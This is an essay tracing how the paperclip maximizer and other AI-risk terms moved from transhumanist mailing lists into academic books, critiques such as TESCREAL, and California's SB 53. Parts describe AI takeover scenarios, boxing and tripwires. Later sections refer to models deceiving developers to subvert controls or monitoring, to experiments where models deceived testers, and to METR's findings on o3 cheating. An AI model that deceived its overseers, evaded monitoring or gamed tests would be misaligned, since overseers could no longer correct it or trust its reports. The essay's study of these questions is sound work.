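Long before the renaming, LessWrong members joked about the example, calling the AI Clippy after the animated paperclip that offered help in older versions of Microsoft Office. Someone used an account under that name to play a paperclip maximizer of modest intelligence trying to reason with humans. The idea also spread outside the site, and LessWrong's list of related posts links to articles in *The Guardian* from 2014 and *The Economist* from 2016.

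Far more people met the paperclip maximizer through *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game by the designer Frank Lantz, which a LessWrong member linked to on 13 October 2017. The player makes and sells paperclips to buy upgrades. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* reported that the upgrades automate more and more of the work until the game is basically playing itself, and that several of the outlet's staff were addicted. The game puts the player in the AI's position. A player who wants the number of paperclips to go up will accept each upgrade for the same reason the AI would, and may not think about the people in the story at all.

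Business Insider used Bostrom's paper to explain the game but made the common mistake of suggesting that a superintelligence with badly defined goals "might not realize" how much harm it was causing. In Bostrom's argument, the AI could know exactly how much harm it was causing, so greater intelligence would not by itself make it safer.

People also apply the image to companies. A corporation knows more than any of its employees, focuses narrowly on profit, and can improve its own methods. The comparison fits the first two premises of the thought experiment well, since a firm can very competently pursue a goal that nobody would choose for the whole world. It fits the other two badly, because companies depend on workers who can resign and customers who can leave, and governments can fine them or break them up.

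The Rhizome essay applied the image to the people who build AI. It argued that a superintelligence was unlikely to destroy humanity of its own accord, but made an exception for one developed by a monopolist who had persuaded a president to nationalize Silicon Valley and put him in charge. Such an AI could destroy the world for its own narrow ends, the essay argued, because its makers behaved that way themselves. This attributes the danger to the owners' goals rather than the machine's, much as Hibbard had done in 2003.

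A few writers have defended the paperclip world. *The Last Paperclip*, a short story posted on LessWrong, tries to make the best case for the view that a superintelligence is good enough if it is interesting, even if it does not share human values. Its author added that nobody should build a paperclip maximizer.

In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun accepts that such an AI would be catastrophic for people but suspects its world would be surprisingly rich. The AI would need mines, spacecraft, new sources of energy and a great deal of science. Its machines might cooperate or compete, and might develop something like friendship, hatred or wonder. Arun compares this with evolution, whose only "instruction" was to multiply, yet which led to music and everything else people value. He also expects the paperclip goal to fade unless something enforces it. A machine that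 spent slightly more effort on copying itself and slightly less on paperclips would leave more copies, so making paperclips would eventually become a leftover habit.

By the formal definition, though, the AI would work hard to prevent this. It would allow play and friendship among its machines only where they led to more paperclips, and would remove them when it found a more efficient way to do the same work. The richness would also be temporary. Bostrom pointed out that the expansion of the universe will eventually carry the remaining galaxies out of reach. Once no more matter arrived, the AI could add to its total by turning its mines, spacecraft and scientists into paperclips too. Arun's world is therefore possible only if the AI at some point fails to be a paperclip maximizer.

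## How the vocabulary reached academic and public debate

Most people who have heard of the paperclip maximizer learned of it from a book, a talk or a press article, and never read a message on Extropians or SL4. The writers who passed on the lists' ideas kept some of the terms and replaced others, and usually credited a person or a published document rather than a mailing list.

### Bostrom's early papers

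Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) listed ways humanity might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. His example was Yudkowsky's Riemann story, though he did not name the mathematical problem. He explained the error in Yudkowsky's terms, as raising a subgoal to the status of a supergoal, and cited version 0.9 of the Friendly AI document.

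The paper's first audience had close ties to the mailing lists. Bostrom had presented an earlier version in April 2001 at a Foresight Institute gathering where Yudkowsky also spoke, and he thanked Hanson and Brian Atkins for comments. The paper then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal that transhumanists had founded.

Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reached people further from the mailing lists, beginning with a conference on systems research. It kept "supergoal" and used "friendliness" with a small f, but it contains neither "seed AI" nor "takeoff". Bostrom used "singularity hypothesis" for the idea that superintelligence might emerge from human-level AI within days, which Yudkowsky would have called a hard takeoff. For this he cited Vinge and Hanson's 1998 debate, through which a careful reader could have found the Extropians list, though the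 paper does not mention it. In 2009 Wiley-Blackwell reprinted the paper in *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, an anthology edited by Susan Schneider.

### The Summits and the 2008 volume

The Singularity Institute began holding public conferences, the Singularity Summits, in 2006. Bailey covered the second one for the magazine *Reason* and opened his article by asking whether a superintelligent AI would keep people as pets or turn the entire Earth into "computronium". Yudkowsky had used that word six years earlier in the Riemann example.

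Bailey's article doesn't mention the mailing lists, perhaps partly because of how Yudkowsky presented the subject in his talk. Yudkowsky divided ideas about the singularity into three schools, which he associated with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good. This was a fair account of the main ideas, but it left out the mailing-list arguments in which he had worked out most of his own vocabulary.

The Summit also brought in people who didn't share the institute's outlook. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress was accelerating in general, and pointed out that world output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6% a year over the past century. The 2010 edition of the textbook he wrote with Stuart Russell discusses Friendly AI. Norvig may have picked up the term at the Summit or read it in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008.

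Bostrom edited that volume with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. It covered AI alongside asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, so specialists in those dangers came across the subject too. *Timeline of AI safety* lists Yudkowsky's chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", among the events of that year. The chapter kept the capital F in "Friendly AI", and Yudkowsky said he had proposed the term. He cited Good's 1965 article for recursive self-improvement.

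Later academics could then cite the chapter and nothing earlier. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* refers to it together with Bostrom's 2014 book. The same passage mentions a "soft or collective takeoff", citing a 2017 paper. After two or three rounds of such citation, a term coined in an e-mail looks as if it began in a journal, though this is ordinary academic practice and nobody need have meant to hide anything.

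### Chalmers and the philosophers

Chalmers became interested in these ideas as a student and first heard them called "the singularity" in 1997. An invitation to speak at the 2009 Summit in New York led him to write *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, which the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published in 2010. He thought it was a shame that academics had resisted the subject, and suggested that its speculative flavor might be why.

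Chalmers restated the intelligence explosion as an argument with three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon afterwards there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than any human; and soon after that there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning that a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop the process. A critic now had to say which premise was false. Hanson could accept all three and deny only that "soon" meant weeks, since Chalmers allowed decades for each of the last two steps.

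Chalmers gave the fullest credit of the academic writers. He wrote that most of the discussion had taken place outside universities, including in "Internet forums", though he did not say which ones, and that others had discussed his main themes many times before. He recommended *Creating Friendly AI* as a far more extensive treatment of how to give an AI good values, but credited it to the Singularity Institute rather than Yudkowsky. He also quoted Yudkowsky's 1996 essay on computing speeds that double faster and faster.

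The paper succeeded in getting philosophers' attention. Chalmers later replied to a symposium of 26 contributions, and a university database lists 427 citations of the original paper. According to the database's abstract, the paper encouraged philosophers of mind to take the singularity, transhumanism and mind uploading more seriously.

### *Superintelligence* and after

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was by far the most widely read of the academic works. It was a *New York Times* bestseller, according to the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*. It also used more of the lists' vocabulary than Chalmers had.

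| On the lists | Chalmers, 2010 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed AI | No special term | Seed AI |
| Hard takeoff | AI++ "soon after" AI+ | Fast takeoff |
| AI box | Leakproof singularity | Boxing |
| Controlled ascent | Cautious intelligence explosion | Tripwires (the nearest equivalent) |
| Supergoal | Value | Final goal |
| Friendly AI | Friendly AI | Mostly "the control problem" |

The book also includes the Riemann example, including the term "computronium". Bostrom cited Yudkowsky by name in many places, most fully when discussing coherent extrapolated volition. He avoided the word "singularity" because he thought it had too many meanings and utopian associations.

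Others were dropping the word "singularity" at about the same time. The Singularity Institute sold its "Singularity" brand to Singularity University and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and *Timeline of AI safety* dates the field's separation from transhumanism to the decade that followed. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to the subject, says that people who work on alignment no longer use "singularity" much, but it still explains "hard takeoff" and "foom". "Alignment" was meanwhile replacing "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky had coined "Friendly AI", but the summary of *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter he and Bostrom wrote for a Cambridge handbook, refers only to ensuring that AI "operates safely".

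Coverage of *Superintelligence* credited the examples to Bostrom alone. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, wrote that he "created" the paperclip maximizer. In her version, the machine collects paperclips, then makes itself more intelligent, and later buys and steals paperclips. Bostrom's 2003 paper has none of these steps, but LessWrong's old entry described an AI that collected and bought paperclips. Chen may therefore have been retelling, directly or at second hand, a story that people on the web had developed together. Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein's paperclips*, reprinted from *The Economist*, traced the idea of an intelligence explosion to 1965, and the idea of machines that turn on their makers to Mary Shelley.

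In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book, a bestseller written for the general public, called for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. It mostly uses "superintelligence" and "alignment" where Yudkowsky used "seed AI" and "Friendly AI" in 2001. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize inner alignment failure most, because companies grow AI systems by training them rather than designing them. The book does not trace its terms to the mailing lists.

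### The critics' case

In 2007, the rhetorician Dale Carrico considered it important that the words came from a small group of transhumanists. He argued that talk of superintelligence, endless life and unlimited abundance gave old religious hopes a technical form, and that it distracted people from political questions about technologies that already existed.

The best-known version of the criticism uses the acronym *TESCREAL*, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is closely related to Extropianism and looks forward to humans merging with technology and spreading through space. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around LessWrong. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and longtermists hold that effects on the far future are among the most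 important considerations in ethics. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, coined the term while writing a paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The journal *First Monday* published the paper in 2024.

Gebru and Torres argue that this group of ideologies is a main reason companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that people who expect AI to kill everyone share a worldview with people who want to build it as fast as possible. Both think advanced technology could create a "posthuman" civilization among the stars, but they disagree about whether AI will bring it about or prevent it. Torres also points to people who link the ideologies, such as Goertzel, a former Extropian who popularized the term "artificial general intelligence", and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor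 in DeepMind who helped found two organizations that study existential risk.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, also charges that the ideal behind the project comes from twentieth-century eugenics and that companies use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for the harm their systems already do. In support of the first charge, Torres cites a racist e-mail about intelligence that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s. Bostrom has apologized, though Torres thinks he did not take back the claim itself. Torres also quotes a passage from *Existential Risks* on the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children. The quotation is accurate, but Bostrom went on to say that IQ scores had been rising dramatically and that genetic change was too slow to matter. His account of superintelligence does not depend on the passage.

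Another part of the same paper supports the critics much better. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His categories of existential disaster included any future in which people survive but can never become posthuman. Bostrom's 2002 classification would therefore count it as a catastrophe if humanity lived in peace and good health for a million years but never enhanced itself and lost the chance to do so, though most people would call that a success. An official who adopts "existential risk" because it sounds like a neutral term for extinction may also be accepting that judgment.

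Terranova (2025) argues that nobody agrees on what "intelligence" means, so predictions of superintelligences taking over the world rest on a black box. Chalmers had already accepted part of this, writing that AI+ and AI++ make no sense unless intelligence can be compared between systems. He assumed for most of his argument that it can. Two other books of 2025, Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* and *The AI Con* by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, brought related criticisms to general readers. Bender and Hanna treat predictions of doom as another form of hype, because they too make the product sound enormously powerful.

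### The defenders' case

One of Carrico's readers replied in 2007 that an argument can be sound wherever it came from, and drew a comparison with medicine. People take both homeopathic remedies and antibiotics because they want to get well, so we cannot learn from their motive which of the two works and have to examine the substance itself.

This is right about arguments we can examine ourselves, but less convincing about judgments we have to take on trust. If someone who has hoped for superintelligence since youth says they strongly feel it will arrive within ten years, their hope is a reason to give that report less weight, just as a drug company's funding is a reason to look harder at its trial.

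The defenders can also show that people with no connection to the lists had the same worry. *The Singularity Prophets* (Current Affairs, 2020), though critical, quotes Turing as saying in 1951 that we should expect machines "to take control" at some stage. *Timeline of AI safety* adds the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 about the moral and technical consequences of automation. Russell later credited Wiener with stating the problem clearly. The timeline also includes the legal scholar Richard Posner, whose 2004 book on catastrophes discussed AI at some length.

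Posner's case is particularly good evidence of independent agreement with the lists, because he made what they would have considered a mistake. He worried that AIs would become self-aware and refuse to be "bossed around by a dumber species". Yudkowsky had spent much of September 2000 arguing that an AI would have no such resentment unless somebody gave it one. Posner had evidently not absorbed that discussion, so he probably concluded by himself that advanced AI might be dangerous. But he didn't share the lists' reasons for thinking so, and his agreement is therefore not evidence for those reasons.

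In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres, Ozy Brennan concedes more, accepting that the label identifies assumptions shared by opposing sides of Silicon Valley's AI debate, much as "liberal democracy" identifies what Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat everyone who accepts one of the ideas as a believer in all of them. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Globaia, which summarizes Gebru and Torres's paper sympathetically, also cautions that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views described.

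Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. If you expect that AI might drive humanity extinct within thirty years, you will worry about it, and if you don't, you will worry more about climate change. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it." That is true only when the danger is fairly large. A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which justifies a great deal of caution on anybody's ethics. But if a project would lower the risk by only one part in a billion billion, the expected saving is far less than one life, counting only people alive today. If we also count the 10⁵⁸ digital people who might live in the future, an estimate of Bostrom's that Torres quotes, the expected saving is 10⁴⁰ lives. In this case the conclusion depends on the philosophy, and the critics are right to ask who chose it.

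Concern about AI risk also fits transhumanism less well than the acronym suggests. In an essay for IEET, an institute that promotes the ethical use of technology for human enhancement, Steve Fuller calls Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because Bostrom treats risk as a threat instead of an opportunity. The practical advice has reversed since 2003, when Bostrom concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "as soon as possible", though with great care, partly so that it could protect us from nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and Soares now want nobody to build it. As Brennan points out, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research too, so people with different worldviews can support the same policy.

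Finally, the defenders argue that researchers have turned the old claims into claims they can test. METR's results on cheating by o3, for example, do not depend on anyone's view of the singularity. Such tests support narrower claims about how models behave, but they do not show that a system far more intelligent than people would take over the world, which is the claim the critics mostly have in mind.

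### A question from 2000 and a law from 2025

If the critics are right, a modern policy rule about AI risk should still contain some of the transhumanists' assumptions, whereas if the defenders are right, someone who rejects those assumptions should be able to apply the rule.

Yudkowsky's bonus problem of September 2000 concerned an AI that secretly protects a mistaken goal. California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, covers the most advanced AI models and addresses much the same danger. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. One of the four kinds of incident occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

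| | Yudkowsky's question, 2000 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Hides the fact that it is protecting a mistaken goal | Deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring |
| Why it does so | To keep its original goals | Not specified |
| Which AI | One that can redesign itself | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| What counts as a catastrophe | Losing humanity's future | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
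| What people must do | Design the AI so that they can find and correct the mistake | Report the incident within 15 days of discovering it |

The central idea carried over. In both cases the AI deceives its own makers, and the deception matters before anybody has been hurt. SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury, but it doesn't require either for deception.

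The law keeps the idea but drops almost everything around it. It doesn't mention supergoals, takeoff or superintelligence, and an insurer would understand its definition of catastrophe. It doesn't treat a future without posthumans as a loss, and someone who thinks mind uploading is nonsense could apply every line of it. On this pair, the defenders have the better case. The critics can still object to the choice of subject, since the legislature spent time on rare disasters that it could have spent on problems such as software unfairly rejecting workers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would support the critics better, because its sponsors adopted the terms "superintelligence" and "recursive self-improvement" along with the fear behind them.

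The resemblance also does not prove that the ideas in SB 53 came from the lists. By 2025 several laboratories had published experiments in which models deceived the people testing them, and a legislator who had read only those could have written the same clause.

The law requires a company to report deception once it has discovered it, but does not address Yudkowsky's older question of how anyone would discover it.
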